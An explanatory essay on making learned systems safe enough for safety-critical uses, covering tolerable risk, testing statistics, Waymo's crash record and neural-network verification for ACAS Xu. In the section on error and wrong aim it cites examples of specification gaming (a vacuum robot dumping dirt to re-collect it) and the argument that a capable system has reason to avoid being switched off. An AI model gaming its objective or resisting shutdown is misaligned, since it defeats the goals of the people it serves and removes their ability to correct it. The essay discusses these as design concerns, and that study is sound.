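# Can AI systems be made reliable enough to run infrastructure and take part in government?

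## What "safe enough" means for a system that learns

A learned system is software whose behaviour comes from training on data, or from trial and error, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Such systems already help cars stay in lane and warn of collisions, and engineers are trying them in power grids, factories and operating theatres. Many of these uses are safety-critical, meaning that a failure can injure people or damage property or the environment. Engineers can make ordinary machines very dependable in such places, mostly by writing down what each part must do and checking that it does so. They do not yet have an equally settled way to show that a learned system is safe enough, partly because "safe enough" is hard to define.

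The question reached a wide public in the mid-2010s. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) reported at the time, in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the effects of AI, had held a private conference of AI researchers and other specialists, which was followed by an open letter. The institute explains the stakes in *Benefits & Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a page for general readers. A laptop crash is a minor nuisance, but it matters much more that an AI does what people want when it controls a car, an airplane, a pacemaker or a power grid.

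*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016) sets out the research agenda behind the letter, which more than 8,000 people signed. It divides the ways an AI system can fail to perform as its makers intended into four problems. Verification means proving that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must and must not do. Validity, which engineers more often call validation, concerns whether the specification itself is right, since a system can meet every stated requirement and still behave in ways nobody wanted. Security is protection against deliberate manipulation. Control is people's ability to correct the system once it is running, which Russell and colleagues put as a question: "OK, I built the system wrong; can I fix it?"

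This agenda leaves open how good is good enough. For that, safety engineers have a vocabulary older than machine learning.

### Harm, risk and tolerable risk

Nothing is perfectly safe, and safety engineers do not use the word in that sense. The committee behind the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a study from the body that advises the US government on science and engineering, adapted its definitions from an international guide for people who write standards. Harm is injury to people or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, in the simplest version by multiplication:

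risk = probability of the harm × severity of the harm

The formula puts reactor meltdowns, which are very rare and catastrophic, on the same scale as car crashes, which are common and usually moderate. Tolerable risk is the level a society accepts in a given setting, and a system counts as safe when its risk is below that level.

Deciding whether a system is "safe enough" requires measuring its risk and making a social decision about how much risk to accept, which engineering alone can't settle. The National Academies committee wanted engineers, companies, regulators and the public to take part in that decision, and noted that the acceptable level of risk varies widely. The Wright brothers accepted risks that no airline passenger would accept now, and the tolerable risk for the same aircraft may differ between commercial service and war. Setting the limit on acceptable risk too high leads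 to deaths, but setting it too low can stop a useful technology before it matures.

Commercial aviation shows how safe the method can make a system. In 2022 the fatality risk on commercial jets was 0.11 per million flights, so a person who flew every day would on average go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. Cars are far less safe. Russell and colleagues put US road deaths at roughly 40,000 a year and suggested that if self-driving cars halved that number, their makers might get 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes. Self-driving cars could fall far short of aviation's standard and still save many lives, but people might refuse to tolerate the deaths they cause.

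Scale complicates the comparison further. *Science of Safe AI* (2025) reports on a workshop that the computer scientist Rajeev Alur organised for the US National Science Foundation. Participants agreed that the seriousness of an unsafe action depends on its context. They gave the example of a single bad driver, who does less harm than a fleet of vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice because they share faulty software. Human drivers have no comparable common cause of error, so an average over many of them does not hide this risk.

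### From a target to a safety case

Once engineers have a limit for tolerable risk, they list the hazards, estimate how likely and severe each one is, and design safeguards until the remaining risk falls below the limit. They then divide the limit among the parts of the system. Suppose, for illustration, that a braking system may fail dangerously no more than once in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a failure in any one of the sensor, the computer or the brake is enough to cause an accident, their failure rates add up, so the designer might allow the sensor 4 × 10⁻⁸, the computer 4 × 10⁻⁸ and the brake 2 × 10⁻⁸.

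Suppose no sensor on the market is that good, and the best one fails once in 10,000 hours. The designer can fit two. If an accident requires both to fail in the same hour, and their failures are independent, its probability is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the allowance. This is how engineers build very reliable systems from mediocre parts. But fog that blinds one camera will also blind the camera next to it, so their failures are not independent, and multiplying the probabilities understates the risk.

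Standards turn these allowances into grades. A common scale of "safety integrity levels" runs from 1 to 4. The National Academies committee suggested traffic lights as an example of level 1 and an aircraft's electronic flight controls as an example of level 4. Higher grades require more redundancy, stricter design rules and more testing. The developer then often presents a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires evidence and reasoning for every claim in the argument, so that a reviewer can follow it and look for weaknesses.

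A safety case holds only within the system's operating domain, meaning the stated conditions of weather, place, load and input in which the system is meant to work. Engineers can usually say where that domain ends for a conventional controller, but often cannot for a learned one.

### What training changes

Engineers ordinarily write a specification for every component. For a learned component, training examples take the place of the specification, and they are a poor substitute. Machine learning is used because nobody can define in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a car, but it is also impossible to collect an example of every possible scene. The National Academies committee concluded that specification by data "will always be incomplete", and that safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, meaning that an input between two training examples should get a response between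 their two correct responses. Some learning methods do not satisfy this assumption well. In one well-known demonstration, an image classifier labelled a photograph of a school bus an ostrich after a change that a human eye cannot see. On RobustBench, an established test of resistance to such tampering, researchers had not raised accuracy much above 70 per cent.

A system can also learn the wrong lesson from its examples. Researchers found that a system for telling bears from dogs was using snow in the background to identify bears. It could do well on test photographs from the same collection but fail on a bear photographed in summer, and the problem would not show up in its accuracy score.

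Rare events pose a separate problem because a learning algorithm adjusts a model to reduce its errors over all the examples together. Suppose that a hundred out of a million street images show somebody in a wheelchair. If the model gets all hundred wrong, its accuracy drops by only 0.01 percentage points, and a slight improvement on parked cars can make up for that. Training therefore tends to favor common cases over rare ones, even when mistakes in the rare ones can kill. Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, told Frueh (2025), in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*, that machine learning researchers have generally looked at accuracy in the average case, while safety engineers worry about the worst case.

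The trade becomes more dangerous when the mix of cases changes. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations a system was trained on and those it meets in use. A medical imaging system trained on patients at a university hospital may do worse at a hospital that treats mainly military veterans, where cases that were rare in training are routine. A drone-racing controller that learned by trial and error beat the Swiss champion by half a second, but the human pilots easily beat it after the organisers slightly altered the track.

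Systems that learn are also harder to repair than conventional programs. When a conventional program gives a wrong output, an investigator can in principle find the line of code responsible and correct it. A large neural network holds millions or billions of numbers that training adjusted together, so the error can't be traced to any single one. Some methods can identify the part of an image, or the training examples, that most influenced an output. The National Academies committee compared these methods to debugging tools and judged them too laborious to use on a large scale at present.

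Switching the system off whenever it leaves its operating domain helps when the boundary is simple, such as a map position or the time of day. But if the system has to detect fog from its cameras, the fog detector is itself a learned component with an error rate. Detecting something wholly new is harder still, because a network learns to represent only the features that its training task required. If an object differs from familiar ones only in other features, the network may not detect that it is new.

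There are still good reasons to use machine learning. Rules written in advance work badly on streets and in hospital wards, where no list of possible situations is ever complete, and learned systems have made much more progress there. But because the list is never complete, the usual way of arguing that a system is safe doesn't work in these settings.

### The National Academies study

The study appeared in 2025 and covers what was known by the end of 2024. Its committee, led by George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania, considered only physical harm from systems such as vehicles, medical robots and power grids, and did not cover chatbots. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, supported the work under a contract.

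The committee reported five main findings. Machine learning and safety engineering have different methods, standards and cultures that must be reconciled. Learned systems now match or exceed human performance in many tasks, but they bring new risks to physical systems, including misclassification and vulnerability to attack. Current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and cannot guarantee steady performance across all operating conditions. Combining the two fields safely requires a new engineering discipline with its own research agenda. Guidance on governance has progressed but still needs new standards, regulations and testing methods.

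The National Academies committee wrote that the best image classifier labels 97.0 per cent of pictures correctly on ImageNet, a standard test of object recognition, whereas a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. Existing machine learning methods alone cannot close that gap. The comparison has been repeated more widely than any of the study's findings.

The two figures can't be compared directly because they don't share a unit. The 97 per cent is accuracy per image. The committee gave no unit for 10⁻⁹, though safety standards normally state such a figure as dangerous failures per hour of operation. Frueh's article instead describes a system that is free of error 99.9999999 per cent of the time. Dividing the 3 per cent error rate by 10⁻⁹ therefore gives a meaningless ratio of thirty million.

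Errors per image cannot easily be converted into accidents per hour. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 36,000 an hour, and a classifier that gets 3 per cent of them wrong makes 1,080 mistakes in that time. Most of these would be harmless, such as labelling a bush as a tree, and the system may classify the next picture correctly. But mistakes also come in runs, because an object that confuses the system in one picture will probably confuse it in the next. An engineer would need to know which errors matter and how strongly they cluster, and ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted by the object they show, does not contain that information. The 97 per cent figure also comes from a model published in 2019. Comparing it with 10⁻⁹ shows that there is a real gap, but not how large it is. Nor can 10⁻⁹ be the target for every machine, since ordinary driving falls far short of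 it.

The committee's practical conclusion holds despite the confusion over units. If the component cannot reach the target, the system around it must. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) can detect an obstacle that the camera has missed. A component that reports its own uncertainty can prompt the car to slow down and scan again. When the learned controller seems likely to make a mistake, the system can switch to a fallback, a simpler and well-understood controller. Pappas told Frueh that every use of machine learning in a safety-critical setting needs such guardrails, and called them the most immediate challenge.

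As in the two-sensor argument, the backup must fail on different occasions from the component it protects, and something has to detect when the backup is needed. An overconfident classifier gives no warning. That may be why the National Academies committee, in its third finding, also demanded that developers redesign the components to maintain verified levels of accuracy throughout their operating domain. For large models this is a distant prospect. The committee judged current verification methods to be orders of magnitude behind the best perception models, and saw no feasible way to scale them up to general-purpose language models. Much of the evidence for safety has to come from testing instead, and very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate that way.

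### Advising, acting under supervision, acting alone

How good a learned system must be also depends on how much people hand over to it. It may only advise, as when software marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray and a doctor decides what to do. It may act while a person watches and can step in. Or it may act alone, with nobody able to intervene in time. The car industry uses a finer scale from SAE International, an engineers' association. At Level 2, the car controls both steering and speed, but the driver must stay alert. At Level 3, the driver can stop watching the road but must take over on request. At Level 4, the car needs no human help within set limits.

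When a person checks a system's output, the failure rate that matters is the combined rate of the person and the machine. If software gives a doctor wrong advice in 30 of 1,000 cases and she catches nine in ten of these errors, 3 patients suffer from them. If she catches only half, 15 do. The risk calculation should therefore include automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking, as well as the model's accuracy.

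Human supervision is weaker protection than it sounds. A human controller can lose track of the situation and miss the signs of a coming failure, and the National Academies committee cited research showing that human monitoring breaks down as tasks become more complex and one person watches more robots. Operators also save the most by automating under those conditions. Russell and colleagues had already identified the handover between an automated vehicle and its driver as a problem that needs its own design work.

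### Error and wrong aim

Two different things can go wrong at any of these degrees of delegation. The first is error, when a system has a reasonable task and does it badly. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road at night. US accident investigators concluded that the vision system had failed to identify the pedestrian correctly. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "unknown object", and the car began braking late.

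The opposite case is a system that does the wrong task well. Russell and colleagues described a robot vacuum cleaner that must pick up as much dirt as possible and can also empty its container. Its best strategy is to dump the dirt on the floor and clean it up again, forever. In a similar example from the Future of Life Institute, a passenger asks a car to get to the airport as fast as possible and arrives "chased by helicopters and covered in vomit".

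The logic of verification shows why this worry needs separate treatment. A proof about a system, as Russell and colleagues explained, has the form

if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ.

A flawless proof can still lead to a bad outcome, either because φ is false in the real world or because ψ is not what people wanted. Engineers can at least partly test φ against the world, but they have no comparable test for ψ because "desirable" has no formal definition. Russell and colleagues added that programmers commonly find it harder to write a correct specification than correct code.

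The usual remedies also work differently here. Better training makes failures like Uber's rarer, but it makes the vacuum cleaner more efficient at collecting the same dirt again. A second sensor does not help a system that already perceives its surroundings correctly. A guardrail can help if it is written separately from the goal. A fixed speed limit, for example, would have stopped the airport passenger's car from speeding, whatever its goal. Russell and colleagues also saw a long-term difficulty with human control, the natural last resort. A very capable system that selects whatever actions best complete its task has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot complete the task once it is off. In that case, the design would also have to secure the supervisor's power to intervene.

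It may be hard to tell from an accident record alone which kind of failure occurred. A self-driving car that brakes too late for cyclists may not recognise them in time, or its training may have penalised unnecessary braking so heavily that it learned to wait until it was sure. Training it on more pictures of cyclists would fix the first fault but do little for the second, because there the car is doing what its designers rewarded.

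## Driverless cars: what a record of safe driving can prove

Among machine-learning systems whose mistakes can kill, driverless cars have the longest public record. By the end of June 2026, Alphabet's robotaxi company, Waymo, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, and a federal order requires it to report its crashes. A driverless car can be judged like a taxi driver, by how often it crashes. This works well for common crashes, but for rare ones it takes an enormous amount of driving, for reasons engineers worked out long before these cars existed.

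### Three divided by the hours

Suppose a machine fails at a constant rate of λ times an hour. If we divide a run of t hours into n short, equal intervals, the chance of failure in each is λt/n. The chance of getting through all of them without a failure is (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as n grows.

Now suppose engineers run the machine for t hours and see no failure. A low failure rate would explain the result, but so would a higher rate and some luck. To find an upper limit, they look for the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5 per cent chance:

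e^(−λt) = 0.05

λt = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3

λ ≈ 3/t

If a system runs for t hours without a failure, engineers can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is no higher than 3/t per hour, because at any higher rate more than 95 per cent of tests that long would have produced a failure. A thousand hours without a failure, or about six weeks of continuous running, therefore support a claim of no more than three failures per thousand hours.

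For a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the rule requires 3 billion hours without a failure. Running nonstop, one machine would need about 340,000 years to reach that total, and a thousand machines would need about 340. Any failure during the test would make it longer.

Butler and Finelli (1993), at NASA's Langley Research Center, did a similar calculation for flight software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They used a stricter target, a 10⁻⁹ chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. They found that a tester would wait 1.14 million years for the first failure with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies, though testers can rarely afford more than ten.

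They also considered whether testers could save time by extrapolating from the progress of debugging. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure rate fell from 98 per cent of inputs after the first repair to under 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would reach the target after removing 23 bugs, but the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Having three teams write three versions of the program and letting the versions vote doesn't help enough either. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two of the three will fail together about three times in ten billion hours. But if two teams have made the same mistake, and it makes both their versions fail once in ten million hours, the system will fail about 300 times as often as calculated, and a century of testing would probably not reveal the mistake. Programmers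 do make the same mistakes. In a well-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than they would expect if the failures were independent.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion by asking what a reasonable observer should believe after a test with no failures. If she knew nothing about the system beforehand and has watched it run for t hours without failure, she should give it even odds of running another t hours without failure. If she wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but can test for only a thousand, she must more or less believe before the test that the system can run for a million. They looked for evidence that could justify such a belief, including the developers' past successes, redundant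 versions of the software and proofs. Each kind helped, but all of it together still fell well short of what the most demanding targets require.

These arguments concern conventional software, but the statistics of a run without failures apply equally to a neural network, because they don't depend on what is inside the program.

### From hours to miles

Driverless cars have an easier target, because human drivers are much less safe than aircraft controls. *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), starts from the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that they are no deadlier than the average human driver. A hundred test cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take twelve and a half years to drive that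 far. Google's fleet at the time had 55 cars and had covered 1.3 million miles.

The figure of 275 million miles applies only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent requires far more driving, because it takes about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the same hundred cars would take 400 years to drive. A safer car would need even more driving, because deaths would be less frequent.

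By RAND's method, it takes about 5 billion miles of driving to show that driverless cars are 20 per cent safer than human drivers. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that this and similar estimates rely on the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. The objection matters little at 5 billion miles, because the cars would have been involved in about 43 deaths by then, but it matters more for cars that are far safer than human drivers, because their whole record may include only two or three deaths.

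Injuries are more common than deaths, so demonstrating safety against them takes fewer miles. There are 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of 3/t the cars would need to drive only about 4 million miles without an injury. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could, at least in the ideal case, demonstrate safety against injuries by driving, but could not do so for deaths before putting the cars on sale.

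The industry has since gathered its evidence by carrying passengers. In March 2026, Waymo's cars were driving over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take 42 years instead of 400, but the testing now involves passengers and everyone else on the road.

### Waymo's record

Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside estimated rates for human drivers in the same places: Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. These are the results to June 2026.

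| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| An airbag opens in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on very few crashes, about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. Waymo's cars had 93 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 86 per cent fewer that injured cyclists. The improvement varies by type of crash. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against 404 expected, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, against 169 expected. All these counts include crashes that were somebody else's fault.

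The result depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. Waymo's researchers calculated it from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, since busy districts have more crashes per mile. Because police records miss about 32 per cent of injury crashes, they also raised the human injury-crash rate. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 per cent, rather than 82. They did not make this correction for the other two rows, so the human crash rates there may be too low.

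Waymo's own researchers did this work. Peer reviewers for *Traffic Injury Prevention* checked the method and the results at 7.1 million and 56.7 million miles. For the latest figures, Waymo applied the same method to more driving. Outsiders can repeat the analysis using federal crash reports and the mileage files Waymo publishes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that insurers fund, has also studied Waymo's record, over about 50 million driverless miles. Compared with human drivers, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer with injuries, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*. The results for reportable crashes varied by city, from 76 per cent fewer in Phoenix to 35 per cent fewer in San Francisco and 4 per cent more in Austin,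 where the sample was small. The institute could calculate crash rates only because Waymo volunteers its mileage; companies must report their crashes but not the miles they drive, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) collected several objections to Waymo's figures, including that the company's mileage is tiny beside the 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. This objection is weak because the uncertainty comes almost entirely from Waymo's smaller sample and the number of crashes in it, so the comparison would be hardly any more certain if Americans drove ten times as much.

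Other critics in Infobae's article argue that Waymo is comparing new cars full of sensors with a human fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers, and that the result mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. They are partly right, since the baseline does include drunk drivers and worn-out cars. But by Waymo's account, such braking prevents about half of the crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead, and those are only a quarter of all crashes. It could therefore explain a reduction of about an eighth. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, also compared Waymo's insurance claims over 25 million miles with those for recent models driven by people. Waymo had 90 per cent fewer injury claims, and 92 per cent fewer when the comparison included older cars.

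So there is good evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do in these cities, but it doesn't cover every road. Quartz (2026) noted that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped beforehand, and none of the five cities has much snow.

The evidence about deaths is much weaker. Waymo's 271.3 million miles almost equal Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, and at the 2013 national rate that distance would bring about three deaths. Even a record with no deaths would barely pass the test. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person died. The Waymo did not cause the crash, but the human death rate also includes deaths in crashes where stopped vehicles were hit. Waymo says it has not driven enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths, and reports them together with serious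 injuries.

The fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, especially because the cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk. But this inference depends on the cars having no rare but unusually lethal way of failing, and three serious crashes are too few to test that.

### What the averages leave out

Some dangerous driving never appears in these tables. US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around such a bus while children were getting off. The federal road safety regulator opened an investigation, and the school district in Austin, Texas, counted about 20 similar cases during the autumn. Waymo changed the software in November and in December filed a recall covering about 3,000 vehicles, which meant a software update, not a visit to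 a garage. The Austin district reported that cars kept passing its buses after the November change.

None of these cases injured a child, so none affected Waymo's injury rate. Counting them per mile would not help much either, because cars meet stopped school buses on so few miles that twenty passes over millions of miles is a tiny rate even if the cars often pass those buses illegally. The useful figure would be the share of stopped buses that the cars passed illegally, but Waymo's safety page doesn't give the number of buses its cars met. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that such summary pages can serve as public relations, playing down unusual cases and embarrassing traffic jams.

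San Francisco had a traffic jam of that kind on 20 December 2025. A fire at an electrical substation helped cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, and the company said they crossed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests to remote workers to confirm that it was safe to go. With so many lights out, the requests came faster than the staff could answer, and cars stood waiting in the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

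Asking an office for help was a sensible backup for an occasional broken traffic light. But all the cars relied on the same office, and the blackout made them all need it at once, so their failures were not independent. Human drivers also make mistakes in a blackout, and some cause crashes, but they do not all wait for an answer from the same office.

Counting miles is also less reliable when a whole fleet can fail at once. If each car in a fleet of 4,000, roughly the size of Waymo's, independently breaks down once every 4,000 days on average, the company will see about one breakdown a day and soon know the rate. If instead a hidden fault stops every car at once, also once every 4,000 days on average, each car breaks down just as often, but the company has a 40 per cent chance of seeing no breakdowns in ten years.

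For such a fault, 4,000 cars driving for a day provide only one day of evidence, so the t in 3/t is how long the fleet has been running, whatever its size. Two years without a fleet-wide failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that such failures happen no more than 1.5 times a year on average. A regulator can therefore learn a lot about ordinary collisions from hundreds of millions of miles of driving, but very little about what the fleet will do in the next blackout or earthquake, or after a faulty update.

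### A new version with an old record

The 3/t rule also assumes that the system stays the same throughout the test, but Waymo repeatedly changes its software and hardware. Its 271.3 million miles combine all the versions that have operated without a human driver.

A new version of Waymo's software starts with no miles of its own. If the whole fleet ran it, at 4 million miles a week, it would need about three and a half weeks without a serious-injury crash to show that it is no worse than human drivers on that measure. For deaths, it would need 275 million miles without one, or about 69 weeks. If Waymo replaces each version sooner than that, no single version will drive enough miles to show that it is no worse than human drivers on deaths.

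Waymo argues that combining versions is normal practice, since researchers who study automatic braking often combine products from several manufacturers. This is a fair way to measure the technology's effect on the roads so far, but not to judge whether a new update is safe. For that, the company relies on tests of each version before release and on its safety case.

Miles driven by an earlier version are some evidence about a new one, because the new version usually resembles the last. But Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a repair can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how bad it might be. The only direct way to gain confidence in a repair is to run the system for a long time without the repair causing a failure. Retraining makes this harder because it can change a network's behaviour in situations unrelated to the repair.

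They also gave a formula for judging a method by its past successes. If the method has worked n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the expected chance that it will work next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, a company that has made ten good software releases and no bad ones would have an 11 in 12 chance that the next is good. The remaining 1 in 12 chance of a bad release is far too high when the release goes to thousands of cars.

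Of the several ways companies can add to the evidence, the quickest is simulation, which can run a new version through millions of situations before it reaches a road. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. These results are impressive, but the test includes only crashes that people had, so it cannot reveal a crash that only a computer would cause. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back on their argument and agreed that cheap computing had made much longer tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulator, and the program that marks each answer right or wrong, can be trusted.

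Near misses, such as sudden braking or a gap of a few inches, happen far more often than crashes, so engineers can detect a change in their rate sooner. To estimate a crash rate from near misses, they must know how many near misses occur for each crash. Waymo's figures suggest that such ratios differ from one kind of driver to another. Nearly 6 per cent of injury crashes in the human baseline involve a serious injury or death, compared with under 2 per cent for Waymo's cars. This difference favours Waymo, but a new version could have more crashes for each near miss, and its near-miss rate would then make it look safer than it is.

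A company can also release a new version to a few cars first and extend it if nothing goes wrong. This limits the harm from a bad update and catches common faults well, but it does little to catch rare ones. A million miles without a serious crash on the first cars would show only that such crashes happen no more than three times per million miles, a limit about 14 times the human rate. A small trial also may not coincide with a blackout, and if it did, a few cars might get through without overloading anyone.

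The last reply is that developers already have some confidence in a car before it drives on a public road, because they have taken many precautions. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticised Kalra and Paddock for ignoring everything about a car except the miles it has driven. Its author preferred to ask how much the driving adds to that confidence.

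Suppose engineers are 90 per cent sure that a new version has a tenth of the human death rate, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it has twice the human rate. It then drives 100 million miles without a death. A version with the lower rate would do this about 90 per cent of the time, and one with the higher rate about 11 per cent. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the version is more dangerous than human drivers falls from 10 per cent to about 1.4 per cent. This takes much less driving than the 275 million miles that the simple rule requires.

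Most of that reassurance comes from the engineers' 90 per cent confidence in the car before the test. If a regulator had thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, the same miles would leave an 11 per cent chance that the car was twice as deadly as a human driver. The starting figure has to come from evidence other than road driving, such as laboratory tests, the design or, for small enough systems, mathematical proof. Regulators have reason to be cautious about a developer's figure. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observed that long and expensive analyses concluding that accidents are as improbable as the rules require are "so often wrong", even when nobody has acted in bad faith.

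## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving what a neural network will do

If a system is small enough, engineers can try to prove how it will behave instead of waiting to see how often it fails. One of the most studied attempts concerns ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. When another aircraft (the intruder) comes near, ACAS Xu issues one of five advisories: a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees a second), a strong left or right turn (3 degrees a second), or "clear of conflict", which means no turn is needed.

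The designers had a computer work out these responses instead of writing them as rules. It used their probabilistic model of how encounters unfold to find the advisory that would best prevent collisions without too many needless alerts. The results fill a large table, which has a score for each of the five advisories for every combination of seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its heading, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose their vertical separation, and the previous advisory. The drone follows the advisory with the best score.

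The table is too big for aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that it took up more than 2 gigabytes even after the designers thinned it by a factor of about 180, whereas a current flight computer may have 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore proposed training neural networks to reproduce the table. They used 45 networks, one for each pairing of nine vertical times with five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five quantities as inputs, passes them through six layers of 50 units, and produces five scores, the lowest of which determines the advisory. The 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes.

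The networks are still a research proposal. The versions that Christensen and colleagues worked on in 2026 were simplified proofs of concept, and no collision-avoidance system in service is publicly known to use neural networks of this kind.

An engineer can read every entry in a table, but a network also produces outputs for all the situations between the entries, and any of them could be wrong. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations could cover every distance and angle, because there are infinitely many.

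### From a range of inputs to a proof

Each unit in these networks, called a rectified linear unit or ReLU, multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds the results to a constant to get a number z. It then outputs max(0, z), which is z if z is positive and zero otherwise. A network of these units is a long formula, which a program called a verifier can analyze without running it on examples.

The engineer first gives a range for each input, such as all distances and angles at which the intruder is close and straight ahead. She then writes the property she wants as an inequality on the outputs. For example, if the network must never report "clear of conflict" in that range, she requires that this advisory never has the lowest score. The verifier searches the range for an input that breaks the inequality. Any such input is a counterexample she can examine. If the verifier proves that none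 exists, the property holds for every input in the range, including those nobody has tested.

A network with one input and two units is enough to show the method. Let x lie between 0 and 1, and let

y = max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − 2x)

Suppose the engineer wants to prove that y is never more than 1. The quickest method is to carry the range of x through the formula. As x goes from 0 to 1, 2x − 1 goes from −1 to 1, so the first unit's output is between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second unit, so their sum is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows both units to reach 1 together, when the first reaches 1 only at x = 1 and the second only at x = 0.

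The verifier can then split the problem at x = 0.5, where both units switch on or off:

- If x is between 0 and 0.5, the first unit is off, so y = 1 − 2x, which is at most 1.
- If x is between 0.5 and 1, the second unit is off, so y = 2x − 1, which is also at most 1.

The two cases cover every x, so together they prove that y ≤ 1. If the engineer had tried to prove that y ≤ 0.9, the first case would have produced a counterexample, x = 0, where y is 1.

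Splitting works because the formula has no bends left once each unit is fixed as on or off. It becomes a set of linear equations and inequalities, which computers have solved efficiently for decades. But the number of cases doubles with each unit. Two units have four on-off combinations, and the 300 units of an ACAS Xu network have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. No computer could check them all, so a useful verifier has to avoid nearly all of the splits.

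### Reluplex

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a verifier that could do this for the ACAS Xu networks. Earlier tools had handled only networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve linear inequalities. It treats each unit's input and output as separate variables and at first allows them to violate the rule max(0, z). It then repairs the violations one at a time, and splits on a unit only after repairing it five times.

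Each split also narrows the possible ranges elsewhere in the network. If a unit's input must then be positive, or must be negative, Reluplex doesn't need to split on that unit. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the units settled all the others.

They tested ten properties, some on a single network and others on most of the 45. The times below are totals for the runs that finished.

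| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| For a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 hours |
| With the intruder directly ahead, the network never reports "clear of conflict" (two versions) | 42 for each | All proved | 11 hours |
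| With the intruder near and approaching from the left, the network advises a strong right turn | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the network never advises a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| With a large vertical separation after a weak left turn, the network advises "clear of conflict" or another weak left | 1 | Counterexample | 11 hours |
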